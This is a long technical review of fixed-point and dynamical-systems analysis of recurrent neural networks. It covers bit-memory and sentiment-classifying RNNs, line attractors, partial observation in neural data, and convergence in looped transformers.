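A near miss like this was to be expected, because some pulse strength between too weak and strong enough must leave the state on the boundary between the two memories, and states on a boundary often move towards a saddle. The test is still informative because the state approached a saddle that the search had already found. The test covered only one of the 24 transitions that flip a single bit, though the others presumably work in much the same way.

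The count also gives some evidence about how the network is organised. Three separate switches, each with two stable positions and one unstable point between them, would have 3³ = 27 fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 with two and 1 with three. This total is close to 26, but the types don't match. The trained network has a fixed point with four unstable directions, which three such switches could never produce, so it must be more complicated than that, even if the search missed some points. Sussillo and Barak noted that some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, unlike in networks that people had designed to store eight patterns.

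### Producing waves and storing numbers

A network that stores bits is an easy case for the method because its state is at or near an attractor most of the time. A network of 200 units that produced sine waves was harder to analyze, since its state kept moving around a loop, far from any fixed point. A constant input set the frequency of the wave to one of 51 values, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time.

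Sussillo and Barak kept the input at its constant value during the search, because each value gives a different F. For every frequency they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop, with two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The two unstable directions had a complex pair of eigenvalues whose imaginary part closely matched the frequency of the wave. (The four slowest waves had a second fixed point outside the loop, which they set aside.)

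This is strong evidence, because the Jacobian at one fixed point predicted the speed of a movement some distance away, for 51 separate inputs. The Hartman–Grobman theorem doesn't guarantee that the linear approximation holds that far from the fixed point, so Sussillo and Barak compared the terms of the Taylor expansion. The linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one on all 51 loops. But the linear approximation cannot explain the size of the wave, because with unstable eigenvalues the wave would grow forever. The nonlinear terms must stop the growth.

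Their last network, with 100 units, was a test of slow points. It received pulses with random values between −1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart, and had to output the average of the latest two, which requires storing two continuous values. An engineer might build a plane attractor for this, a flat sheet of fixed points with one dimension for each value. The trained network had an approximate version, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. At each one, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 directions decayed quickly. The search also found two points with q around 10⁻²¹, which may be true fixed points or ghosts. The difference hardly matters because drift on the sheet was negligible over a normal trial of roughly 30 seconds.

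To test the linear approximation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems. They collected 2,000 slow points and, at each moment, updated the state using the Jacobian at the nearest one. After a new pulse, the network has to store the new value and move the previous one into the place of the older one. The patchwork's mean squared difference from the real network was 0.0067 for storing new values and 0.074 for moving previous ones. The second difference is not small, since pulse values spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance of about 0.33. The patchwork captures the broad mechanism but is a fairly rough substitute for the network.

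They also added random noise to the weights. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.006, the output drifted, but the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average and the sheet of slow points remained in roughly the same place. They did not explain why the sheet survived, but *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) does, with a theorem about whole surfaces. If states move towards a surface much faster than they move along it, a small change to the weights shifts the surface only by a distance of about the same order as the change. This helps because the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which deals with single points, does not apply to those with eigenvalues of zero.

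### Why the method fitted these networks

Sussillo and Barak knew the update rule exactly, so they could calculate q and the Jacobian without estimating them. They could also read the whole state, and the rule stayed the same over time once they fixed the input. Because tanh is smooth, the Jacobian exists everywhere. They started their searches from states the network used, which made the fixed points they found more likely to be relevant to the task.

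The condition on the input can fail when a network receives something new at every step. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies such a case in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that here classifies an image over a series of internal steps. Each step has its own attracting fixed point, and the network's state lagged one step behind. On average, the state was 41.4 units from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one.

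The method was still useful there, but the fixed points of an untrained control network were also attracting. This property therefore comes from the network's design and not from what it learned. The three-bit result is less open to this objection because random weights would be unlikely to produce eight attractors that match the eight memories.

A smooth function is nearly linear close to a point, but a network changing from one memory to another has to cross the space between fixed points, where smoothness doesn't guarantee that a linear approximation is accurate. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, repeated the three-bit task with a gated recurrent network of 100 units. When they ran the linear approximations forward for many steps, errors accumulated until the predicted path diverged,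 so they could use the approximations only to predict one step ahead. It was also unclear which fixed point to linearise around when the state was between several.

They then trained a network together with its own linear approximation, penalising any difference between the two. The approximation now stayed close to the network for whole trials, but the fixed points had changed to eight, all only marginally stable, with two or three eigenvalues typically within 0.025 of 1. The same thing happened when they started from the weights of an ordinary trained network. So the task alone does not determine the fixed points, and other networks that store three bits need not have the 26 found in Sussillo and Barak's network.

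### When most of the neurons are missing

Neuroscientists would like to use the same method on brains, but they can record only a small fraction of the neurons in most circuits, and they don't know F. They often train a model to reproduce the recordings and then analyse the model instead. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), tested this approach on artificial circuits whose mechanisms they knew.

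They built two circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which stores a continuous quantity along a line of nearly fixed points. The other was a feedforward chain, which maintains a signal by passing it from one pattern of activity to the next. They recorded 5% of the neurons in each and fitted a linear model with five internal variables.

The models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to be line attractors. Qian and colleagues scored each model by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its two longest decay times. Earlier work had treated a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest pattern in each lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. The real chain circuit had no such slow pattern. The number of neurons in a chain roughly limits how long its memory can last, so a model with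 five variables cannot imitate a long chain. It can reproduce the slow activity only by having a slow direction of its own.

A fixed-point analysis of such a model would describe the model accurately but give the wrong account of the circuit. Fitting the recordings better would not reveal the mistake, because the fit was already excellent. Missing neurons don't always have this effect. In linear circuits with symmetric connections, partial recordings did not produce false attractors, and the models recovered the real line attractor.

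The chain also shows that eigenvalues can be misleading even when no data are missing. The chain's memory lasts much longer than that of a single unconnected neuron because its patterns feed into one another. Yet all the eigenvalues of its weight matrix are zero, which alone would suggest that its activity fades as fast as the single neuron's. A researcher with the complete circuit could discover the longer memory by simulating the circuit or examining the whole matrix, but not from a list of eigenvalues.

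Other tests with known answers gave similar results. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), reconstructions from very few neurons can stray far from the true dynamics even when the underlying equations are known. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish in which one group of neurons depends on input from another. A model with no constraints on its wiring largely missed this input and relied on false connections within the receiving group. After a strong disturbance, it also oscillated in ways that the simulated circuit did not.

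A second model received a map of which connections between the two groups existed, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of signs and strengths, and its activity stayed close to the real circuit's after the disturbance. Knowing the wiring can therefore make up for some of what recordings leave out. Disturbing the circuit is also a better test than fitting its ordinary activity, and Qian and colleagues likewise recommend direct perturbation as the way to confirm a suspected attractor. Incomplete recordings need not be a problem with an artificial network, because researchers can record every unit.

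### Fixed points that the search misses

Minimising q is not guaranteed to find every fixed point, even with complete access to the network. Calculating F at a point is an easy way to check that it is fixed, but showing that there are no others is much harder. The three-bit network therefore has at least 26 fixed points and may have more, and the same caution applies to any claim that a network has no further attractors.

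When Katz and Reggia wrote *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (2016), they knew of no efficient method that finds all the fixed points of an arbitrary network. Their method chooses a direction and follows the curve of states where F is parallel to that direction. Every fixed point belongs to this set of states, because F is zero there. In one network of 64 units, the method found 694 fixed points that an existing solver missed, but it missed 476 that the solver found.

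The fixed points that the search finds also depend on the states it starts from. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses Sussillo and Barak's search on a network that switches between two rhythms, but starts from only six states for each rhythm. One is based on the average activity, and the other five are slight variations on it. These may be enough to find a fixed point near the middle of a rhythm, as in the sine-wave network, but the search could easily miss a saddle between the two rhythms.

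In networks of ReLU units, one can find fixed points exactly because the units are piecewise linear. Each unit is either on or off, so a network of N units divides its state space into up to 2^N regions, and the update rule is linear within each region. One can solve for the fixed point of each linear rule, which is a fixed point of the network if it lies inside that rule's region. Checking every region soon becomes impossible as N grows, since a network of 100 units can have about 10³⁰ regions.

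Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), made the search much faster. Their program solves the equation for a randomly chosen region and, if the solution lies in a different region, tries that region next. It also finds cycles, which are repeating sequences of network states that a search for fixed points alone would miss. The solutions are exact, but the program may stop before it has found them all.

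Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, found a way to guarantee a complete list for some networks. Their method requires the weight matrix to have low rank, which means that the connections can drive the state in only a few independent directions. If the rank is R, all the fixed points lie in an R-dimensional space. The switching boundaries of N ReLU units divide that space into at most

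C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

regions, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units from N. With 100 units and rank 2, this comes to 5,051, few enough to check one by one.

Pals and colleagues' exact method found all 17 fixed points of a rank-2 network that remembered an angle. Eisenmann and colleagues' program generally missed some when given the same number of matrix calculations. However, the exact method needs much more computation as the rank rises, and in some cases Eisenmann and colleagues' program could finish first. The exact method also does not apply directly to the three-bit network, because tanh units are not piecewise linear. A researcher who needs a complete list of fixed points may therefore have to choose a type of network that the method can handle before training it.

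## A line of fixed points in networks that classify reviews

The networks in Sussillo and Barak's paper did small artificial tasks. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the same method to networks that judge whether real reviews are positive or negative. They found that the networks store a running total of the evidence as a position along a line attractor.

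They used 500,000 reviews from Yelp (a website for rating businesses), 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. On each collection they trained a plain or "vanilla" recurrent network and three kinds with gates, the LSTM, the GRU and the UGRNN. The gates control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. The paper's main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

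### Five hundred points along a curve

Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied the LSTM's hidden state as a whole because the activity of individual units during a review was hard to interpret, and because they knew of evidence that selective units are no more important than others. They collected the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the states varied most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance. In untrained networks that processed the same reviews, the states varied in many more directions.

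As the network reads a review, its state traces a path through this small space. The state starts near the middle, moves one way at words such as "amazing" and the other way at words such as "horrible", and hardly moves at neutral words. After the last word, the network calculates a single logit, w·h + b, where w is a vector of weights called the readout. The sign of the logit determines whether the network classifies the review as positive or negative.

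The search found about 500 approximate fixed points in each design when the input was set to zero. In the LSTM, these points lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout, so the state's position along the curve gives the network's classification of the review so far.

### How the network adds up evidence

Near a fixed point, the linear approximation to the network is

Δh(t+1) = J_rec Δh(t) + J_inp x(t)

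Here Δh is the state's displacement from the fixed point, and x is the current word. J_rec is the Jacobian, and the matrix J_inp describes how a word pushes the state. If k more steps follow a word x, its contribution to the final state is J_recᵏ J_inp x. We can write this as a sum over the eigenvalues λ of J_rec:

Σ λᵏ (ℓ · J_inp x) r

Each eigenvalue λ has a left eigenvector ℓ and a right eigenvector r. The dot product of ℓ with the change a word makes to the network's state gives the amount the network stores, and r is the direction in which it stores that amount. After k steps, the fraction that remains is λᵏ, which is almost all of it if λ is close to 1.

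The two eigenvectors can point in different directions. For example, if J_rec has the rows (1, 1) and (0, ½), its left eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1 is (1, 2) and its right one is (1, 0). If a word pushes the state by (0, 1), the dot product of that push with the left eigenvector is 2, so the network should end up storing 2 units along (1, 0). Repeated multiplication by J_rec gives (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.25), (1.75, 0.125) and so on, which approaches (2, 0) as predicted. The push is at right angles to the storage direction, (1, 0), so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that the word has no lasting effect.

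To express an eigenvalue as a length of memory, we set λᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ) and solve for the time constant:

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

The time constant is the number of words after which a word's contribution has shrunk to about 37% of its original size. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the contribution of a word at the beginning must last about that long to affect the final classification.

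| Eigenvalue | Time constant in words | Share left after 175 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 17% |
| 0.9 | about 9 | almost none |

In the LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of roughly 100. All the others decayed faster, so only a few directions could carry information from the start of a review to its end. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concentrated on the slowest.

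### Four predictions

The paper derives four predictions from the hypothesis that the network uses a line attractor.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fixed points form a roughly one-dimensional curve aligned with the readout | Locate about 500 fixed points and compare their main direction with the readout | They formed such a curve |
| Each fixed point attracts nearby states, which then stay almost still | Run the network without input from random states, and calculate the eigenvalues | The state nearly stopped within a few steps, and only a few eigenvalues were near 1 |
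| Positive and negative words have separable effects | Calculate J_inp x for positive, negative and neutral words | Positive and negative words pushed in opposite directions, and neutral words had little effect |
| The network adds up these effects along the curve | Compare the top right eigenvector with the curve's direction | They overlapped far more than random vectors would |

The labels for the words came from a separate, simpler classifier, so the network's behaviour did not determine which words counted as positive. However, plots of the states had already suggested a line, so the hypothesis was not entirely independent of the data. The last two tests are therefore the most convincing. A curve of fixed points could exist without the words pushing the state along it, but the eigenvectors show that the words do push the state in that direction.

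All four designs gave similar results on all three collections, with one clear exception. The vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation.

### What the line leaves out

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested the linear approximation by using it to predict the LSTM's next state from its current one, linearising around the nearest fixed point each time. The typical error was about 10% of the size of the state. A single word may move the state by only a small fraction of its size, so this error could be large compared with the change being predicted.

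Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. However, a linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so a linear system can do most of this task.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives little assurance that a linear approximation is valid here, because it excludes eigenvalues of exactly 1 and a line attractor needs one very close to 1. Smith and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it has not seemed to matter much in practice.

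A bag-of-words model is a simpler classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word, so it ignores word order. On Yelp it scored 93.37%, above the vanilla network (92.96%) but below the LSTM (95.05%) and the GRU (95.84%), which was the best of the four networks. On IMDB it beat all four.

A line attractor that adds up positive and negative words does much the same thing as a bag of words. The fixed points therefore explain how the network does the part of the task that a much simpler model can also do, but not the LSTM's extra 1.7 percentage points, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected came from phrases such as "not bad".

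### How the networks handle "not"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied how a GRU trained on Yelp reviews uses context. Shuffling the words of each test review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to near that of a bag-of-words model, so its advantage over that model depended on word order.

The study began with an invented language in which words had values from −2 to 2, "extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the values of the next four. A GRU trained on this language also had a line attractor. Ordinary words moved the state along the line, but "extremely" pushed it off the line for one step and "not" for four. J_inp differs off the line, so words have a different effect there. After "not", for example, "good" pushes the state in the negative direction.

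They did not know in advance which words in real reviews would behave like this, so they measured how much J_inp changed after each of the 10,000 most common words. The largest changes came after words such as "not", "never" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in where these modifier words moved the state. Displacements along them decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words, so the effect of a "not" fades within a phrase or two.

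Analysing modifiers required a change to the method, because they take effect at states that the network soon leaves. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo linearised the effect of the next word at those temporary states instead of at fixed points. The modifier directions were also missing from the top two principal components, so the earlier paper's plots could not have shown them.

They then tested the explanation by removing, at every step, the part of the state that lay along three modifier directions. As the explanation predicted, the GRU could no longer handle "not awesome" or "extremely awesome", but it still added up ordinary words. Its accuracy fell to about the level for shuffled reviews, while removing three random directions made almost no difference.

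Another test in this paper added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model. The plain model scored 93.57% on Yelp. A version in which 400 modifier words temporarily rescale the words after them, each with its own strength and decay time, scored 94.76%. The fullest version scored 95.63%, which closes about 90% of the gap to the GRU. It also has several extra weights for every word in the vocabulary, so some of its gain may come from flexibility and not from the mechanism. But the smaller version adds only 800 numbers and closes about half the gap.

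The fullest version also includes two effects that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had not expected. The GRU's starting state acts like an intensifier, so the first words of a review count for more. The last words also count for more, because a word's initial effect on the logit is larger than its lasting effect and takes about 50 steps to settle. Both effects are small. Removing the first lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and removing the second lowered it by 0.05.

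The LSTM handled modifiers much as the GRU did. The vanilla network had no clear modifier directions and hardly distinguished "awesome" from "not awesome".

### From two classes to many

A line is enough for two classes because the network needs to track only one number, the balance between positive and negative evidence. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended the analysis to more classes. For news articles on three topics, the fixed points filled a rough triangle with one corner for each topic. With N classes, they generally formed a shape with N − 1 dimensions rather than N, because the network only has to track the classes' scores relative to one another.

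The data can reduce the number of dimensions further. Five unrelated categories would need four dimensions, but star ratings from one to five have an order, and their fixed points lay roughly in a plane. Aitken and colleagues could predict such reductions from a table of how often each word appears in each class, without looking at the network. This supports the idea that the shape comes from the task and the data. A stronger penalty on large weights during training could also reduce the number of dimensions.

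The pattern does not extend to every kind of text classification. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* studied networks that sort short requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. The states again varied in only a few directions, often fewer than the six that Aitken and colleagues' rule predicts, but the fixed points did not form a continuous surface. The four networks whose fixed points the paper lists had 3 to 5 separate attractors and 4 to 16 saddles, depending on the network's design and size.

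There were fewer attractors than intents, so the intents could not each have their own. The final states still formed seven clear clusters, each aligned with the readout for one intent. Perhaps a network that processes only a short sentence does not need to hold evidence in a stable state, because the readout can identify the intent while the state is changing. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would explain why long reviews produce a line attractor and short requests do not.

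The same paper trained a GRU on a second set of requests, about air travel, almost three quarters of which had the same intent. Common intents formed separate clusters, but most of the rare ones merged into a single region. The network was 93.7% accurate overall but never correctly identified requests about meals, which had only six training examples.

### Do networks trained on one task agree?

If each training run produced a different mechanism, analyzing one network would be little help in understanding another. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three artificial tasks. The tasks were the three-bit memory, producing sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. The networks had the same four designs as those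 in the study of reviews, with various sizes and training settings.

They first compared the shapes that the states formed, using a standard measure of similarity. The shapes depended heavily on the network's design. Some trained networks resembled untrained networks more than they resembled trained networks with a different nonlinear function.

The fixed points were much more consistent. For the three-bit task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned each network into a graph, with its fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. They estimated these probabilities by starting the network 100 times from just beside each fixed point. The graphs were very similar across designs. For the adding task, all the designs had approximate line attractors, although vanilla networks stored the total in one direction and gated networks spread it over many.

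This agreement partly results from how they made the comparison. They could only compare graphs with the same number of nodes, so they discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which were less than 10% of the total. Those networks were the most likely to have used a different mechanism.

Later work found more variation between networks and identified some of its causes. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks, including bit memory and sine waves. They compared the networks' weights, how their states changed over time, and their behaviour on trials longer than any in training. The table shows how each change affected the differences between networks.

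| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| More change to the network's features during training | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Harder tasks seem to allow fewer mechanisms but more sets of weights that implement each one. This is encouraging for fixed-point analysis, which describes a network's dynamics rather than its individual weights. But none of the four tasks involved text, and networks with similar dynamics did not always behave similarly in new conditions.

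The choice of task also affects how much the networks' mechanisms vary. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) found varied mechanisms for a simple task in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. It notes that the three-bit and adding tasks lead to more uniform mechanisms, but leaves the reason open. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), even networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions.

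Training can also steer networks away from fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if its activity was linearly predictable from the activity of earlier ones. The later networks still solved their tasks, but without fixed-point attractors or surfaces of slow points. They kept information in patterns of activity that changed over time, and some did better than the usual solutions in difficult new conditions. These tasks therefore do not require fixed points, although ordinary training tends to produce them.

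Line attractors may be among the more robust solutions. When Smith and colleagues trained networks together with their linear approximations, the fixed points changed for the three-bit task but stayed much the same for the adding task. Even so, researchers who find a line attractor in one network should check for it in several independently trained ones, as *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* recommends for mechanisms in general.

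### A condition that depends on training

After training, the states of the review classifiers stayed close to a line of fixed points. Training produced this low-dimensional structure, which the networks' design does not guarantee. The states of untrained networks with the same equations spread over many more dimensions when processing the same reviews.

Low-dimensional states alone do not establish this condition, because the networks that detected intents had them without a line or surface of fixed points. A researcher also cannot safely ignore the directions in which the states vary little, because these included the GRU's modifier directions, which accounted for most of its advantage over a bag of words.

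## Fixed points in ordinary and looped transformers

The recurrent networks that stored bits and classified reviews applied one rule repeatedly, so their fixed points showed where their states would settle. Comparing two kinds of language model gives a fairly direct test of how much this repetition matters. An ordinary transformer applies each of its layers once, while a looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times.

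### Layers as time steps

If we treat the layers of an ordinary transformer as time steps, the system is non-autonomous, because each layer has its own weights. We could look for a state that layer 7 leaves unchanged, but layer 7 is applied only once, and layer 8 might move that state a long way.

The forward pass is also short. A system takes time to approach an attractor. The standard measure of chaos, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which nearby states separate over unlimited time. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that transformers have only 6 to about 100 layers, so these concepts need finite-time versions.

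Multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers together shows how a small change to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculated exact Jacobians for three language models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions at each position, but small changes reached the last layer's output along only about seven effective directions. In OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from about 326 before training to about 42 at the end, so training produced much of this bottleneck.

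They then removed the part of each Llama Jacobian that its eigenvalues do not capture, and the number of surviving directions rose from seven to about 45. Eigenvalues alone would therefore have been misleading, as they were for the feedforward chain that stored a signal without any slow direction. We can learn from the Jacobians how disturbances spread through the model, but not what the surviving directions represent.

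### Text generation

Text generation does apply the same rule repeatedly, but the state is the whole context, which grows with every token. The model can never return to an earlier state, so it has no fixed points in the strict sense. Farid notes that people who call a repeated phrase an attractor are describing only the most recent tokens.

The dynamical account has nevertheless worked best for repeated phrases. A program usually divides the logits by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. If the repeated token's logit exceeds the next highest by Δ, the second token is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely as the repeated one. With Δ = 5, this ratio is 0.7% at T = 1 and 0.005% at T = 0.5.

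Farid found that escapes from repetition in GPT-2 and Pythia follow the Arrhenius law, the same formula physicists use for a particle escaping from a well. This is unsurprising because the formula follows directly from how the program calculates probabilities. The more informative finding is that the gap Δ widens as the repetition continues and then levels off. Farid used the analysis to design three methods that control GPT-2's temperature or roll back its text. They removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature.

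In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) looked for chaos by making tiny changes to the vectors for a prompt and following the model's hidden states as it wrote its answer. The states separated in sudden jumps but stayed within bounds, which is typical of chaotic systems. Attention and MLP layers enlarged disturbances, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted this. The jumps may largely reflect the choice of tokens, because once a disturbance changes one token, the model is continuing a different text. This sensitivity could explain why tiny numerical differences lead to different answers, but it doesn't explain how the model reaches an answer.

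In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured more than 25,000 trajectories from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as they reasoned about law, science, code and mathematics. The average cosine between consecutive steps of the final-layer state was about −0.4 in all cases. Anderson concludes that the states zigzag instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors, and suggests that attention and MLP layers pull in opposite directions.

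A cosine of −0.4 has a simpler explanation. If the successive states h₁, h₂ and h₃ were unrelated points scattered around an average in a high-dimensional space, the cosine between the steps h₂ − h₁ and h₃ − h₂ would be about −0.5, because h₂ appears in them with opposite signs. The measured value is therefore close to what we would expect with no dynamics. Anderson's other main result is harder to dismiss. A trained predictor that used only the start of a trajectory, with a trained decoder to read its output, identified the answer to legal tasks 63.6% of the time, 10 percentage points better than the baselines.

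### Looped models and cyclic fixed points

A looped language model restores the repeated rule:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

Here F is a block of several layers, h holds the vectors for all positions, and e is a representation of the input text. Since e stays the same from loop to loop, the system is autonomous for any given text, just as a recurrent network is when its input is constant. Many of these models also have ordinary layers before and after the loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) divides eight models by whether they receive e at every loop or only at the start. Huginn and Parcae are among those that receive it at every loop, while Ouro receives it only at the start and has to carry it in its state.

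Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether the states of looped models converge. They ran four models for 128 loops on 256 mathematics problems and measured how far each earlier state was from the final one. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model converged quickly, but Ouro kept drifting.

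When a loop converges, the vectors can still change from layer to layer within it. For example, suppose a loop has two layers, the first halving a number and the second adding 3. Starting from 0, the number at the end of each loop is 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. At 6, the first layer outputs 3 and the second outputs 6 again, so each layer's output stays constant from one loop to the next while the state cycles between the two values. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point, and they prove that whenever the whole block reaches a fixed point, every layer in it does too.

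The attention patterns then have to settle as well. The query and key matrices are the same in every loop, so a head that receives the same vectors must produce the same pattern. If X(t) is a layer's input at loop t and S(X) is the resulting pattern, then

‖S(X(t)) − S(X(t−1))‖ ≤ C‖X(t) − X(t−1)‖

where C depends on the layer's weights and on how large its inputs can be. The reverse does not follow. Ouro's attention patterns were also very similar from loop to loop over the first eight loops, although its state was drifting, and they changed only later. Stable attention is therefore weak evidence of a fixed point.

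Part of the convergence comes from design, not training. When Blayney and colleagues tested networks with random weights, every version without repeated input was unstable. Supplying the input again stabilised most of them, but not those with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation. They also trained small models, using at most 16 loops, in which a number ρ set how much of the old state carried over directly to the next loop. With ρ = 0.25, the model stayed stable well beyond 16 loops, while with ρ = 1 its state kept growing and its predictions got worse. Since only ρ differed, this is good evidence that stability lets a model run for more loops than it did in training.

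### What a loop forgets

Supplying the input again on each pass lets the loop's fixed point depend on the input. In the example above, the input sets only the starting number, and every starting number leads to 6. If the second layer adds the input e instead of 3, the loop settles at 2e, which is different for every input.

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves a general version of this. If a loop depends only on its current state, then for almost any choice of weights its fixed points are isolated. A continuous line of them would require a Jacobian eigenvalue of exactly 1, and a slight change to the weights would normally shift that eigenvalue. The input can then affect the final state only by selecting which of these fixed points the loop reaches, as the pulses do in the three-bit network.

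A long list could still be useful, but it is hard to learn because the influence of the starting state shrinks exponentially near an attractor. In the example, that influence halves with each loop, so only about a millionth is left after 20 loops, and training receives almost no signal about how the input should matter.

Labovich trained small looped transformers on chess, sudoku and running sums over strings of bits. Networks that did not receive the input again at each loop scored 0% on the running sums in every configuration. They did better on chess and sudoku, but still worse than networks that received the input at each loop. Only the running sums were tested on longer problems than those used in training, at 512 bits instead of 32. Labovich argues that a list of fixed points learned at one length is largely useless at another.

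The theorem concerns where a loop's state ends up if the loop runs indefinitely, so it does not rule out a useful answer before the state settles. Over a limited number of steps, slow points can preserve a continuous quantity, as they did in the network that averaged two pulses. Ouro can therefore work without repeated input when it runs for only a few loops.

### Tokens that settle at different times

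The state of a looped language model includes a vector for every token, and these vectors can converge after different numbers of loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a token in Huginn as converged once its vector changed by less than 2% per loop and stayed below that threshold. The rank correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it needed was only 0.14, and some tokens converged before others that came earlier in the sequence.

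This is slightly surprising, because each token draws on those before it. Presumably a token can come within 2% of its final value while earlier tokens that barely affect it are still changing. A researcher who wants to linearise Huginn around a fixed point therefore has to check every token, because convergence may not spread from left to right.

Huang, Shi and their colleagues also describe a test of convergence. A looped model normally stores separate attention keys and values for each loop. If its states have converged, the keys and values from the final loop should work in place of the others. This replacement barely changed Huginn's accuracy on mathematics problems but caused Ouro's to collapse, as expected from the difference in their convergence.

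### Predicting how long a loop takes

Fixed-point analysis can give precise predictions in very small looped models. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, trained networks with states of about 16 numbers to decide whether a quantity was positive or negative. Fifteen networks reached perfect accuracy, but their dynamics differed. In some, strengthening the evidence made the fixed point for the wrong answer merge with a saddle and disappear, leaving a slow region like the ghost in Sussillo and Barak's example. In others, the fixed point became unstable without disappearing, or survived at every strength tested.

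For networks of the merging kind, the local derivatives predict how many loops, τ, the state takes to pass through the slow region. If the evidence is a small amount ε above the merging point, and λ is the largest relevant eigenvalue at ε below it, then τ(1 − λ) should approach π as ε shrinks. Kim measured this product as 3.146 ± 0.017 across seven networks. Because the prediction has no adjustable parameters, the match is unusually strong support for the analysis, though only for a very simple decision.

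*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studies FPRM and HRM, two looped puzzle-solving models whose states oscillate as they approach a solution. Park and Rusch used the Jacobian at the solution to find the slowest oscillation, halved or removed it once, and let the model continue. The linear approximation correctly predicted the response and the number of loops saved. But when they suppressed the oscillation in FPRM before the answer had formed, the model performed worse. The analysis explains how the model settles near a solution, but the oscillation seems to help earlier in a way the analysis does not identify.

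### From convergence to an algorithm

Many different computations can end at the same fixed point. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limits several common measurements. Once a loop has converged, skipping further loops changes nothing and successive Jacobians agree, regardless of how the model reached that point, so finding the algorithm requires examining the earlier loops.

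Zhang and colleagues did this in looped transformers with at most 25 million parameters. In one task, the input was a list of ways to rearrange four objects, and the output at each position was the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The models solved the positions in order, at a constant rate per loop. This rate closely matched the minimum needed to solve every position within the loops available in training, so a model trained with 16 loops for 32 positions solved about two per loop. When they replaced states partway through, this damaged some positions but not others, and the boundary between the two groups moved at the same rate.

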